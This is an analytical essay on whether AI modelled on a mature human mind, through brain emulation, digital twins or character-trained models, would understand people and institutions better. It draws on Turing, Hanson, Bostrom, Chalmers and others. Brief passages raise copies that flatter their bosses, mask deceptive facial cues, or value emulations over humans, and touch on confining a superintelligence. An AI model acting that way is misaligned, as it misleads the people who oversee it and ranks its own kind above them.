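# Whether an AI modelled on a mature human mind would understand people and institutions better

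## What the claim says and what it is compared with

Engineers might model an artificial intelligence (AI) on an experienced adult by copying the adult's brain, fitting a program to the adult's recorded behaviour, or training a program to act like such a person. Some writers expect an AI made in one of these ways to understand people and institutions better than other AI does. They reason that by the age of forty, a person has learned how to deal with others, how offices and courts really work, and how to manage himself. An AI modelled on that person would start with this knowledge, while another AI would have to acquire it. Nobody has yet copied a human brain into a computer, so the evidence on either side is indirect.

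The claim covers three abilities, and an AI could be good at one and poor at another. The most familiar is understanding people. For example, a nurse hears a patient say that he is fine, notices that he has not touched his lunch, and chats with him about his dog until he mentions that he is in pain.

An institution, such as a court, a firm or a ministry, is an organisation together with its lasting rules, roles and habits. A builder who wants planning permission before winter understands the planning authority if he knows that its committee meets monthly, that an incomplete drawing will delay him by a month, and that the clerk will look over a draft if he asks politely. The published rules probably mention only the monthly meetings.

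Self-management means keeping to goals, pacing work, controlling impulses, noticing one's own errors and knowing when to ask for help. For example, an accountant manages herself well if she finds two mistakes in her figures at six in the evening, stops, and asks a colleague to check the sheet in the morning.

Someone could know every relevant fact in these examples and still handle the situation badly. A new manager may have read that people resent being criticised in front of colleagues, yet correct a subordinate in a full meeting because he thinks his remark is friendly advice. He lacks practical understanding, which is the ability to act well in real situations and includes skills a person cannot fully put into words.

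The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave an example of why written rules fall short. A driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a fault might light both. Stopping is perhaps safest, though it may cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that no set of rules could cover every case, but denied that this set people apart from machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can be conscious of and act on, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to the body and hold whether or not anyone can state them. The distinction matters for copying a mind because an adult's brain produces the behaviour that calms a difficult colleague even if he cannot explain how he does it.

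"Understand" here refers to what a system can do. The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that behaviour is not understanding. He argued that a man who knows no Chinese could answer written Chinese questions well by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. We can set this objection aside here because it applies equally to every digital system in the comparison, including a copied brain, and because a tenant who asks an AI how to handle his landlord needs good advice whatever goes on inside the machine. González Fernández (2025), in *The Feasibility of Turing's Child-Machine*, draws a stronger conclusion from Searle's case. He argues that programs lack introspection and critical reflection, and so cannot go back over the meaning of the rules they follow, which he thinks real learning requires. If he is right, this lack should affect how programs behave, and that can be tested.

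80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from a careers-advice organisation, raises the possibility that copied brains would inherit human motives and be easier to interpret than other AI. This claim is related but separate, because someone can understand people very well and still have bad motives, as a good swindler does.

### Turing's adult and child machines

In the same 1950 paper, Turing compared the adult mind with a simpler starting point. He had proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, and he wanted to know how to program a machine to play it well. He guessed that about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would be enough. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away (60 × 1,000 ×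 365 × 50 is about 1.1 × 10⁹). He thought a quicker method was desirable.

Turing noted that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He thought the teaching would take about as much work as teaching a human child. An experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection, but expected the process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can design a remedy.

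He thought the machine would be hard to teach. Roughly speaking, the amount of information that reaches a pupil through rewards and punishments cannot exceed the number the teacher gives, so the machine would also need some language in which to take instruction. He joked that it could not go to school without the other children making excessive fun of it. This would be a problem for a machine meant to learn about people, because much of what a child learns about them comes from other children treating the child as one of their own.

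Turing thus preferred to start with a child machine because it would take less work. He did not think an adult mind less worth having, since the child machine was to be educated into one. His estimate of the work needed to simulate an adult mind also assumed that programmers would write it by hand. Copying an existing mind would not require them to compose it, so his estimate is an argument against writing adult minds by hand but not against copying them.

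Turing's trials with child machines went poorly. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in *Child machines* that he had to simulate them with pencil and paper, and that the one he tried to train with "pleasure" and "pain" signals learned so slowly that he called the result disappointing. She also reports that, by his standard, such a machine has grown up when it has both discipline and initiative. Discipline means reliably carrying out instructions, and initiative means trying new combinations of what it has learned and making its own choices.

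In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik (2019) gave a different reason for Turing's preference. She treats childhood as a distinct kind of intelligence suited to exploring, in which children learn a great deal by trying many things, most of them useless. Adults exploit, meaning they use what they already know to get things done. She compares this shift from exploring to exploiting to simulated annealing, a search method that begins with large random jumps and gradually narrows to small ones. Planning, focused attention and impulse control help adults act effectively, but make it harder to gather as much information as possible.

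Gopnik is usually cited in support of the child machine, but her account also gives some support to the adult model. The strengths she assigns to adults come close to the definition of self-management, so a designer who wants that ability has reason to start from an adult. However, she also reports that adults are not very flexible at working out new problems, and that flexibility on social problems peaks in adolescence. An AI with an adult's settled habits might therefore cope badly where those habits no longer fit. In her later work, "mature" also doesn't refer to a single peak. *Three Intelligences*, Wonderfest's announcement of one of her talks, adds elders, whose thinking she characterises by care and teaching.

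Recent papers have revised Turing's picture of the child. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) disputes his comparison of the child's mind to a nearly blank notebook. It points to evidence that humans have core knowledge, basic cognitive structures on which later skills build, and argues that language models are unreliable at tasks people find easy because they lack this knowledge. If that is correct, a child machine needs more built into it than Turing hoped. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes children as building theories about how and why the world changes, whereas most current systems only predict what comes next. *Formal Raising* (2026) drops the literal child and keeps only Turing's idea that intelligence results from a structured course of development.

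### Three ways to model an AI on a mature mind

Copying a brain is the most literal way to model an AI on a mature human mind. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's parts and their interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. The person whose brain is copied is the template, and fidelity is how closely the copy matches the template in the respects that matter for behaviour. Economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) asks what would happen if people learned to do this before they learned to build human-level AI by other means. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a Scientific American interview, Hanson compares emulation to running old software on a new computer by writing a program that makes the new machine look like the old one. Nobody has to understand how the software works, though people would still have to understand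 how brain cells work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo, distinguishes the scan of a particular brain from the rules by which its cells compute and change, and judges neither close to ready for a human being.

A digital twin is a model built to predict what one particular person would say or do. Its builders fit it to that person's interviews, questionnaires or past decisions, then check its predictions against answers they held back. Researchers can do this now, without a brain scan. The method is limited by what was recorded. If the nurse never told anyone why she sat down by the bed, no transcript contains the reason, although a model might be able to infer it from a long enough list of her choices.

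Developers can also train a text-trained model to act as a mature character. A text-trained model is an AI system, such as a large language model, that learned mainly from the writing of very many people. The developers decide what the character should be like, perhaps patient, frank about its mistakes and slow to take offence, and train the model towards answers that fit. They need not base the character on any one person. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group chatbots with Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit as invented figures through which people pass on information, though a chatbot has a statistical model of text behind it. On that view, the chatbot is mature in the way a wise judge in a novel is wise. Unlike a reader of the novel, however, a user can ask the chatbot about their own dispute and see whether the advice works.

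### The rivals

The obvious comparison for an AI modelled on a mature human mind is a text-trained model not specifically modelled on one. Such a model has learned from the lives of far more people than any one adult has met. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that fairy tales, novels and film scripts are full of words for what people think and want, and can serve as large training sets for inferring mental states. Children also learn partly from stories, but they learn from pretend play, conversation and other company too.

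Gopnik has been sceptical of this rival, the language model. In the Association for Psychological Science column *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, she likened asking whether such a system knows about the world to asking whether a university library does. She was writing in the days of GPT-3, an early language model, and the models have changed a great deal since. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. If an adult's practical understanding gives any advantage over text, unusual cases are a likely place to find it. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether emulations would reveal much about human values that people and language models could not reveal more cheaply, and one can ask the same about practical understanding.

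Some of the candidates overlap with the rival because they can also be text-trained models. A chatbot with a mature character is one, and builders can make a digital twin from one too. The fair comparison for such systems is with the same model before anyone added the character or the personal record. Only a brain emulation would not depend on training on text.

The other rival is a machine raised from scratch, a descendant of Turing's child machine. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make the current case for it in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They write that AI models learn essentially nothing once deployed, because human experts choose the data and retrain the models from outside. They propose a system that learns by observing and by acting, with a controller that switches between the two as needed. Such a machine could learn about people by dealing with them, as a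 child does. But their paper is a roadmap, and no machine raised this way has come close to adult competence, so for now only the text-trained model can take the tests.

### The four premises

The argument for the claim depends on all four of its premises. If only the last one were false, an AI modelled on an adult would be capable but no better than the alternatives.

1. A mature adult has valuable practical understanding, stored in the brain. Psychological studies of adults bear on its value, and cases of brain injury on where it resides.
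2. A copy can keep it. Emulations of small animals give some evidence about copied brains, and the accuracy of digital twins gives some about copied behaviour.
3. It still works in the copy's new circumstances. With no copied person to observe, this rests mostly on argument about what a different body, speed and social position would do to an adult's habits.
4. Other kinds of AI have less of it. Researchers can check this directly, with tests of social understanding and with the record of AI assistants in real work.

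## The argument that a copied adult mind keeps its practical understanding

A skilled adult can do many things that she cannot explain. A labour negotiator may hear an employer say "final offer" and know that a better one will follow, yet be unable to tell a trainee what gave it away. Anyone who wanted to write a program with this ability would first have to find out what it consists of. Supporters of brain emulation think that copying avoids the problem. Their argument has three steps:

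1. Years of bargaining changed the negotiator's brain, and those changes let her hear the difference.
2. An emulation reproduces the brain's parts and their interactions, including the ones that experience changed.
3. The emulation therefore reacts to the employer's words and tone as she would.

The engineers don't need to know which changes matter or how those changes produce the skill. If the argument is right, copying also preserves faults. A negotiator's copy would keep her ability to spot a bluff, but also her mistaken assumption that young managers are weak.

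### Knowing the parts without understanding the whole

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) argues that engineers might be able to copy a mind without understanding it, because an emulation needs only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its state changes. Someone could know how every cell in a patch of cortex responds to signals and still not know why the patch is organised that way.

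They also separate emulation from simulation. Suppose a system has a state x(t) at time t, receives an input I and produces an output O. Its state changes by a rule f, and its output depends on its state through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the system if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system only if F is also the same as the system's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

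A digital twin is meant only to simulate a person, and it may match her recorded answers through a very different process. An emulation uses the same process she does, so its builders have some reason to expect it to respond as she would in situations the records don't cover. A negotiator, for example, often shows her most useful skills in such situations.

Nobody could meet the strict definition for a whole brain. Even three connected nerve cells can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the model and the brain would grow until the two behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a copy behaves as the original might have behaved. That should be enough for practical understanding, since the negotiator herself would not say exactly the same things if the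 same day were repeated.

Whole brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, finer detail stops affecting behaviour. Computers have such a level, so a programmer can imitate an old machine bit by bit without tracking the currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains turned out to be like turbulent fluids, which have no such level. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants expected to need at least a model of individual nerve cells firing, and perhaps the cells' electrical and chemical states too. One participant, John Fiala, thought a coarser model would probably lose what makes one person's brain different from another's. The argument for copying an adult mind depends on preserving those differences, because it relies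 on one adult's experience.

Engineers would also need more understanding than the slogan suggests. Even according to the roadmap, they need some theory of brain function to tell which data matter and to test whether the model works. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion post from an online reading group, leaves open whether the first working emulation will require little cognitive neuroscience, as the roadmap proposes, or a great deal, as the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth has suggested.

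It is particularly hard to test whether a copy has kept a person's practical understanding. The roadmap ranks levels of success in emulation. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of normal human behaviour and can learn as humans do. An individual emulation, which ranks higher, also keeps most of one person's memories and skills and resembles that person's brain more than any other. The inheritance argument needs an individual emulation, but the criterion is loose. A copy could resemble the negotiator more than it resembles anyone else and still negotiate worse than she does, if her advantage depended on the few skills it lost.

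Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists a level of success above emulating an individual, at which the emulation can fill a social role and be accepted in it, for example by doing every task of a normal human job. They say it is not obvious how far success at the lower levels would lead to this. They leave the question aside, but it matters to anyone who hopes to employ a copied negotiator.

### Hanson and Bostrom on inherited skills

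In his 1994 essay, Hanson drew the economic conclusion that copies could start work at once, because they would not need raising to adulthood and then training in a profession. He thought a good enough model of the brain's small units must exist, because ordinary physics is finite and local and because brain states survive small disturbances. He also expected failures along the way, since a copy with errors in details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion would probably go mad.

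In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson forecasts a society of emulations, or "ems". An em keeps the mental habits and style of the person it was copied from, along with many human desires. He expects ems to go on wanting sex and lasting romantic partners, although they reproduce by copying. Employers would first copy people at the peak of their careers. Competition would then lead to most wages going to copies of about a thousand people, roughly as elite as today's heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. These workers would behave like people who win and keep power now, flattering their bosses more and criticising them less.

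Flattering a boss well takes some understanding of the boss, so Hanson does claim that copies would be good with people. But part of that competence would come from competition. If only the thousand most productive minds were kept, the world would be full of socially able workers even if each had lost a little of that ability in the copying.

Hanson says a lot about institutions, but mainly about those that ems would build, such as decision markets and complex auctions. He does not show that an em would make good use of what the person it was copied from knew about a county court or a personnel department. If ems replace those institutions with better ones, that knowledge goes out of date. He noted in the 1994 essay that every job is somewhat different, and that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues. A copied contract lawyer would know contract law on her first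 day at a new firm, but she would still have to learn how the firm worked in practice.

In Hanson's forecast, a mature template also matters only for a limited time. After the first scans, he expects employers to prefer scans of young people, who learn better. Most ems would still have a subjective age of 50 or more, close to the age at which he thinks productivity peaks, but many would have matured at work as ems after being scanned young.

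Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, makes the most direct statement that understanding would carry over. He says a completely successful emulation would reproduce the original intellect with its memory and personality intact, and he distinguishes three grades of success:

- A high-fidelity emulation has all the knowledge, skills, capacities and values of the original brain.
- A distorted emulation can do mostly the same intellectual work, but some of its dispositions are significantly non-human.
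- A generic emulation is rather like an infant. It lacks the adult's skills and memories, though it can learn most of what a normal human can.

Only the high-fidelity grade clearly supports the inheritance argument, and Bostrom thinks the first emulations would probably fall short of it. He measures success by whether the emulation can do intellectual work, which a distorted emulation might do without keeping the original's practical understanding. A distorted copy of the negotiator might draft a flawless pay agreement but fail to notice that the people across the table were furious, if its own feelings no longer worked like theirs. The generic grade would be a very expensive way to build Turing's child machine, because it would still have to learn what the adult knew.

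Bostrom gives a reason to expect other AI to do worse, at least at first. He thinks most artificial minds would be extremely alien, with different strengths and weaknesses from ours, and that engineers would have to make a substantial, deliberate effort to give them anything like love, hate or pride. He adds that such systems could eventually overcome any early weakness. He was writing before large language models, which learn from human writing and so pick up at least the vocabulary of love and pride without anyone building it in. His contrast between copied minds and other AI is therefore weaker for today's text-trained models than for the AI he had in mind.

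### Chalmers and Eth on inherited values

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that an emulation would behave approximately as the brain does and so count as AI. He calls AI that starts from an emulated or enhanced human "human-based". Such systems would probably share the basic values of their human sources, where "values" covers goals, desires and preferences of all kinds. Less basic values could shift with circumstances. For example, emulations that value their own survival might value emulations more than biological people do.

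Chalmers recommends trying for human-based AI first, and one benefit he mentions is that we would understand such an AI better. People know human imperfections well, so a copied mind would at least have familiar faults. He doesn't claim that the copy would understand people better than other AI would. He comes closer to the opposite when he discusses confining a superintelligence, warning that one with access to human texts could easily model much of our psychology. That warning concerns a system far beyond human intelligence, so we can infer little from it about ordinary ones. He says of institutions only that the social, legal and political role of emulations would raise difficult questions.

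One of Chalmers's remarks helps the inheritance argument. He points out that an AI might become much better at programming without becoming better at solving social problems or making peace, and he treats how closely these abilities are linked as an open question. If the link is weak, a copied adult could keep an advantage in dealing with people for some time after other systems had surpassed her at mathematics.

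Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares three ways to build AI with general human-level ability: designing it from scratch, borrowing some principles from the brain, and emulating a particular person. Eth follows Bostrom in ranking the brain-inspired route as the most dangerous. Such a system would be messier than a designed one, and so harder to give chosen values, but it would not be similar enough to a human to inherit compassion. Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve that falls at first as designs get closer to the brain, then rises steeply near full emulation.

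An AI could partly resemble an adult brain and still have very little of the adult's practical understanding. A system built only on the brain's general principles would contain nothing from any particular person's experience. It might learn quickly from its own experience, but it would start out knowing no more about strikes than any other beginner.

Eth also favours emulation because psychologists and psychiatrists could screen a copied person for antisocial tendencies, and because a brain tolerates small errors better than a designed program might. Careful, fast-thinking copies could then help to build the more powerful designed AI safely. Eth reads Bostrom as leaning the other way, because people would go through two risky transitions, first to emulation and then to designed AI, instead of one. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism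 Forum, adds that researchers can't reach a full emulation without producing partial ones, which would make dangerous capabilities available to AI developers. This dispute is about safety, and it could be resolved without showing whether a copy would be good at handling people. Eth does not discuss understanding of institutions.

### Separating values from understanding

Supporters of emulation have thus argued more about what a copy would want than about what it could do, but some of their reasoning may apply to both. Eth asks how anyone could explicitly define fairness or happiness, and thinks a copied human avoids the problem because she already has the values. Nobody can write down how to calm an angry meeting either. If copying a brain preserves a concern for fairness that its owner can't define, it could also preserve a skill she can't describe.

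Preserving practical understanding requires a more faithful copy than preserving basic values, however. Many basic human values, such as affection for one's children or a dislike of pain, probably depend on features that most human brains share, so a species-generic emulation might have them. Practical understanding depends on what a particular person learned, so it requires an emulation of that individual, which is harder to achieve. Even if a copy would have broadly human motives, it could therefore still know nothing about industrial relations.

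A commenter in *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, worries that an emulated human would inherit human evil, and suggests considering intelligent animals that neither hunt nor make war, such as elephants. An emulated elephant might well be gentler than an emulated person, but it would lack the understanding of people and institutions that a wage negotiation requires.

Understanding can also survive a change of values. Chalmers leans towards the view, which he associates with David Hume, that a system with any level of intelligence can have any values. If that is right, engineers could shift a copied negotiator's loyalties to an employer without making her a less shrewd bargainer. Bostrom says that human-like motivations in emulations might or might not be reassuring, depending on one's view of human nature. A buyer who wants good advice has to check the copy's motives and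 its competence separately.

### Choosing whom to copy

One practical advantage of copying, which does not depend on any theory of the mind, is that an employer can choose someone whose judgement already has a track record. For example, a government that wants an AI to mediate strikes could copy a mediator whose settlements have lasted, without first working out what makes a settlement last. If the copy is faithful, the mediator's past results are evidence about how well it will do. A designer who builds a mediator from scratch has no such evidence until the new system has handled some disputes.

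Hanson applies this point to business. Early copies would be better proven than newcomers, so investors would lend more readily to make more of them. Training would also cost less per worker, because an employer could train one copy and then duplicate it.

However, the mediator's lasting settlements reflect more than her judgement. Colleagues prepared her figures, employers in those years could perhaps afford to be generous, and the law obliged both sides to turn up. An employer who copies her brain gets only what she contributed to that success, and her record alone isn't enough to tell how much that was. Comparing her results across different teams and employers would help, and a long career gives more chances to do so, which is a reason to choose an older template. But Hanson expects minds to become less flexible as experience fits them to particular surroundings, so the person with the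 longest record might adapt worst.

People would also disagree about what the record ought to show. Eth hopes that society would copy unusually ethical and intelligent people, partly because most people would rather copy someone better than themselves than someone worse, and partly because such a new technology would attract public debate. But Eth admits that profit could easily outweigh ethics if the choice is left to the market. In a 1994 essay, Hanson writes that investors would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who would accept low wages and still value life when it was hard. Those traits don't guarantee good judgement about people, and someone with excellent judgement might refuse to be copied on such terms.

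The need for consent could further narrow the choice of people to scan. In *The Age of Em*, the first scans destroy the brain, so a person at the peak of her career would have to give up her biological life to become a template. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many early templates might instead be people whose brains had been frozen after death, if permission to experiment on them was easier to get. These people would not have been chosen for their skill in working with institutions.

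Copying a mediator multiplies her blind spots as well as her strengths. If she misreads shy people, she harms a few disputes a year, but ten thousand copies of her would make the same mistake everywhere. Hanson notes that large families of copies would think too much alike for trades that need creativity, but that standardised workers might do better in trades such as contract law, where reputation matters. Mediation needs some creativity and also depends partly on reputation. A government might do better to copy several people with different backgrounds. Eth also favours drawing templates from diverse cultures, but in order to represent what humanity as a whole would want.

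### A negotiator copied at fifty

Suppose engineers scan a 50-year-old negotiator for a hospital workers' union and produce a copy that meets the roadmap's standard for an individual emulation. The scan doesn't harm her, and she goes back to work. What can the copy do?

The inheritance argument applies best to the abilities in the negotiator's brain. She knows the pay agreement almost by heart. She can tell whether the hospital's finance director is stalling because he disagrees or because he hasn't done the sums. She knows that the ministry must approve any large rise and takes six weeks to do it, so a deal struck in July will still be awaiting approval in August. She also knows that she makes careless concessions after ten at night, so she asks for an adjournment at half past nine. If the copying works, the copy should have all of this knowledge of people, institutions and how to manage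 herself. To stay useful, it also needs plasticity, the changes in connections between nerve cells by which a brain learns, because the hospital will eventually hire a new finance director whose habits it will have to learn.

Other abilities depend on her body. She has a low, steady voice that slows an argument down, and she can sit through a twelve-hour session without looking tired. A copy of her brain would know when to lower its voice, but it would still need a voice. The roadmap assumes that engineers would have to model only the brain and some parts of the body to get accurate behaviour. The argument therefore covers her control of her body only if the copy has a good enough substitute for it. The substitute might also change how other people react. Hanson points out that people often catch liars by unconscious signs in the face, and that a copy might have more deliberate control over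 its face than a human does. A finance director who knew this would have reason to trust the copy's expression less.

Much of the negotiator's success depends on what other people think of her. When she says that her members will strike, the director believes her because in twenty years she has never bluffed about it. That belief is in his brain, so scanning hers would not transfer it to the copy. Hanson accepts the general point in his own example of a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied. He supposes, for simplicity, that the original keeps her job, her spouse and her possessions, and that the copy starts from scratch. The copied negotiator would have the advantage of knowing how to earn trust, but would still need time to earn it. If the union made many copies, employers might come to trust or distrust them as a group. Hanson imagines lenders treating copies this way, refusing a loan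 to one if another from the same original had deliberately defaulted.

Her office gives her powers that copying her brain would not transfer. The union's rules let her sign an agreement and recommend a strike ballot, and the hospital has agreed to bargain with whoever holds her post. The copy remembers using these powers and knows exactly how they work, but it has none of them unless the union appoints it and the hospital accepts the appointment. Even if the director couldn't tell the copy's messages from hers, he might refuse to bargain with the copy once he learned which were which.

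Some of the brain-based skills lose more than others without the rest. Her knowledge of the ministry's timetable is useful to anyone who asks. Her habit of quietly naming a figure and then saying nothing works because the director knows that she means it and that she can sign. If the copy tries the same silence, he may just wait for it to go on talking. At first, the union would therefore get more from the copy by having it advise a human negotiator between sessions than by having it negotiate. Even as an adviser, it would have to learn not to rely on its memory of twenty years of being believed, which might lead it to recommend tactics that work only for her.

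## Objections from the copy's new body, speed and social position

A perfect copy of a skilled adult could still fail at the adult's job. Suppose a county court copies its most experienced clerk without losing anything. The copy knows the listing rules, the judges' tempers, and which solicitors underestimate how long their cases will take. But it has no body of its own, it may run far faster than anyone it works with, and it may share the office with hundreds of copies of itself. According to the third premise, the clerk's understanding would still work in these conditions, even though he never worked in them.

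### Losing the body

Dourado, a former student of Hanson's, argues in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy* that emulations would almost certainly go insane. He claims that human minds evolved for life in the Old Stone Age and are badly suited to grain, sweets and days at a desk. He says that 15 per cent of people in developed countries are severely depressed, including 4 per cent of preschool children. In his view, moving from a body to a computer would be a much larger change than moving from foraging to an office. Culture might adapt, but a copied brain's physiology would not evolve.

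The obvious reply is to give the copy a virtual body. Dourado accepts that engineers could simulate a Stone Age diet and send the brain whatever signals it normally gets from sunlight and exercise. But he thinks that for every factor they controlled, there might be thousands that nobody had considered. He also doubts that later attempts would go much better, even if it were ethical to make them.

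His evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. By his own figures, most people in developed countries are not severely depressed, though they live in surroundings he thinks are wrong for them, which suggests that human minds tolerate a good deal of change. The thousands of overlooked factors matter only if sanity depends on some of them, and people already do without several of the more likely ones. Submarine crews, for example, spend months without sunlight. Studies of paralysed people offer a partial test of the rest, since paralysis cuts off many of the signals between body and brain.

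Chalmers's philosophical work supports the virtual-body reply. He argues that life in a simulation can be roughly as good as life outside one, and that people in a perfect simulation would have mostly true beliefs. If he is right, being simulated is not bad in itself. But the first virtual bodies would be far from perfect, and the clerk's copy would remember having a better one.

Others suggest making the change gradually. The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again* recounts Chalmers's thought experiment in which someone's nerve cells are replaced with computer chips a few at a time. It seems odd that the person's consciousness would stop or fade during the process. This supports the view that a copy would be conscious, but a conscious mind can still be mad. Gradual change might be more useful as a research method. Engineers could alter one bodily signal at a time to find out which signals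 a mind needs, instead of guessing them all in advance, but each trial would put somebody's sanity at risk.

Hanson replies that emulations would stay similar enough to humans for ordinary social science to apply to them. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that working life has already varied widely. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Workers in rich countries today accept more open ranking and domination than most foragers would have. People still understand those earlier workers by analogy with themselves, and he expects the same to hold for emulations. His examples show that people adapt to very different working hours and hierarchies, but all of those people had bodies, so the examples can't answer Dourado's doubt that there would be a sane emulation to study.

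Dourado has not shown that insanity is nearly certain, but a milder objection still holds. A copy with a crude virtual body might be sane and talk just as the clerk does, yet lack the bodily warnings he relies on. He stops checking documents when his eyes ache, and he leaves an angry litigant to a colleague when he notices his own pulse rising. Without these warnings, the copy would probably become worse at managing itself before its knowledge of other people suffered.

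### Running fast and working beside copies

Suppose the court runs the copy a thousand times faster than a human brain. When a judge pauses for five seconds before answering a question, the copy waits 83 minutes. If the court sets its list once a week, the copy waits about 19 years between lists. The clerk can tell from the length of a silence that a judge is annoyed, and he knows how soon he can chase a solicitor without seeming rude, but he learned this at human speed. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson notes that fast emulations would notice delays even when talking to each other across a city.

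Some supporters of copying grant that a mind running ten thousand times faster than everything around it might go insane, but they hold that any competent scheme would avoid this. They have given little argument for this claim, but there are plausible ways to do it. The court could run the copy at human speed whenever the copy dealt with people, and pause it in between. The court could also run several emulations at the same high speed, so that they would have each other for company.

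Both remedies have drawbacks. A copy that slows down for every conversation loses most of the benefit of being fast. A fast group would avoid loneliness, but its members would spend centuries talking only to each other, and their knowledge of people outside would become a distant memory. The copy would therefore understand people best when running slowly, which would save the court the least time. It could still use high speed for work that needs little contact, such as reading a long case file in the minutes before a hearing.

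A mature human mind would have no experience of working beside copies of itself. If one copy promised a solicitor an early hearing, the others would have to decide whether the promise bound them. Two copies that agreed in the morning might disagree by evening because they had spent the day differently, while each still assumed it knew what the other thought. Shared blind spots would also weaken institutional checks, such as having one clerk read over an order that another has drafted.

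The clerk's understanding could still be useful despite these difficulties. Adults learn to work in unusual arrangements, and a copy with normal plasticity could learn this one too. But the clerk's experience would not help it much at first, and some of his habits would mislead it. A court that wanted to use what he already knew would do better to start with one copy running at human speed.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

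Even a single copy running at human speed would need to stay in touch with the court. The cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen, commenting on Chalmers in the journal issue that Awret introduced, argued that intelligence depends on constant exchange with the world and with other people. On this view, the clerk's competence depends partly on telephoning the registry, seeing who is waiting in the corridor, and hearing from the usher that a witness has been crying. Without those contacts, he would become a worse clerk even if his brain did not change.

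The argument applies especially well to knowledge of institutions, because so much of that knowledge is local. Knowing that one judge hates late papers is useful only in her courtroom, and only until she retires. The clerk's understanding of people in general would last longer. In thirty years, litigants will probably still be frightened of court and still calm down when someone explains what happens next.

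Hanson accepts part of this point. In the comments on a review of his book on the economics site Econlib, a reader asked why anyone would keep an emulation running after it had finished a task, when they could switch on a copied chef, get a recipe, and switch the chef off again. Hanson answered that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. This also answers Heylighen. A copy that stays in its post and can learn will keep its knowledge up to date as the clerk does, so the objection applies mainly to copies that are frozen or cut off.

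However, owners might have good commercial reasons to freeze their copies. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company whose emulation, Emma, performs much worse after about a hundred subjective years without a reset, so the company frequently returns her to earlier, more productive states. For many bureaucratic tasks, she works best when she believes that she has just had a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. If the court treated its copied clerk this way, the copy would always be rested and cheerful, but it might not know that a judge had retired last spring.

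The court could brief the copy each morning. A briefing would tell it that the judge had retired, but perhaps not that her successor says "I see" when he has stopped listening. Resetting the copy every day would keep it fresh but prevent it from learning on the job, a limitation that Dupoux, LeCun and Malik criticise in AI models. Heylighen's objection therefore applies to an old scan, which is a poor source of knowledge about a particular institution, but not necessarily to a copy still at work there.

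### Copying the most docile people

So far the court has chosen its template for his judgement, but the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, expects employers to choose for docility. Writing on Econlib (2016), he predicts that people would treat emulations about as they treat characters in video games, and that owners would find docile slaves more profitable than defiant ones. In his review of Hanson's book, he asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint.

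Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* gives Caplan's first reason as that most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. His second is that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke. With no moral or legal barrier, owners would follow their own interests.

If Caplan is right, the copies might have little of the understanding that the third premise requires them to use. A docile clerk might notice that the judge had listed nine hearings for a day with room for five and say nothing, and so get little practice at complaining well. Docile copies would also be a poor guide to how other people behave, because most people resent being ordered about and look for ways round it.

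Hanson replies that the most productive people alive today are the best evidence, and that those he knows are not remotely robot-like. He searched the research on productivity for his book and never found a claim that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs. He also argues that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labour, and that employers who want initiative, careful thought or persuasion mostly use other motives. He adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect good treatment as emulations or be killed against their will.

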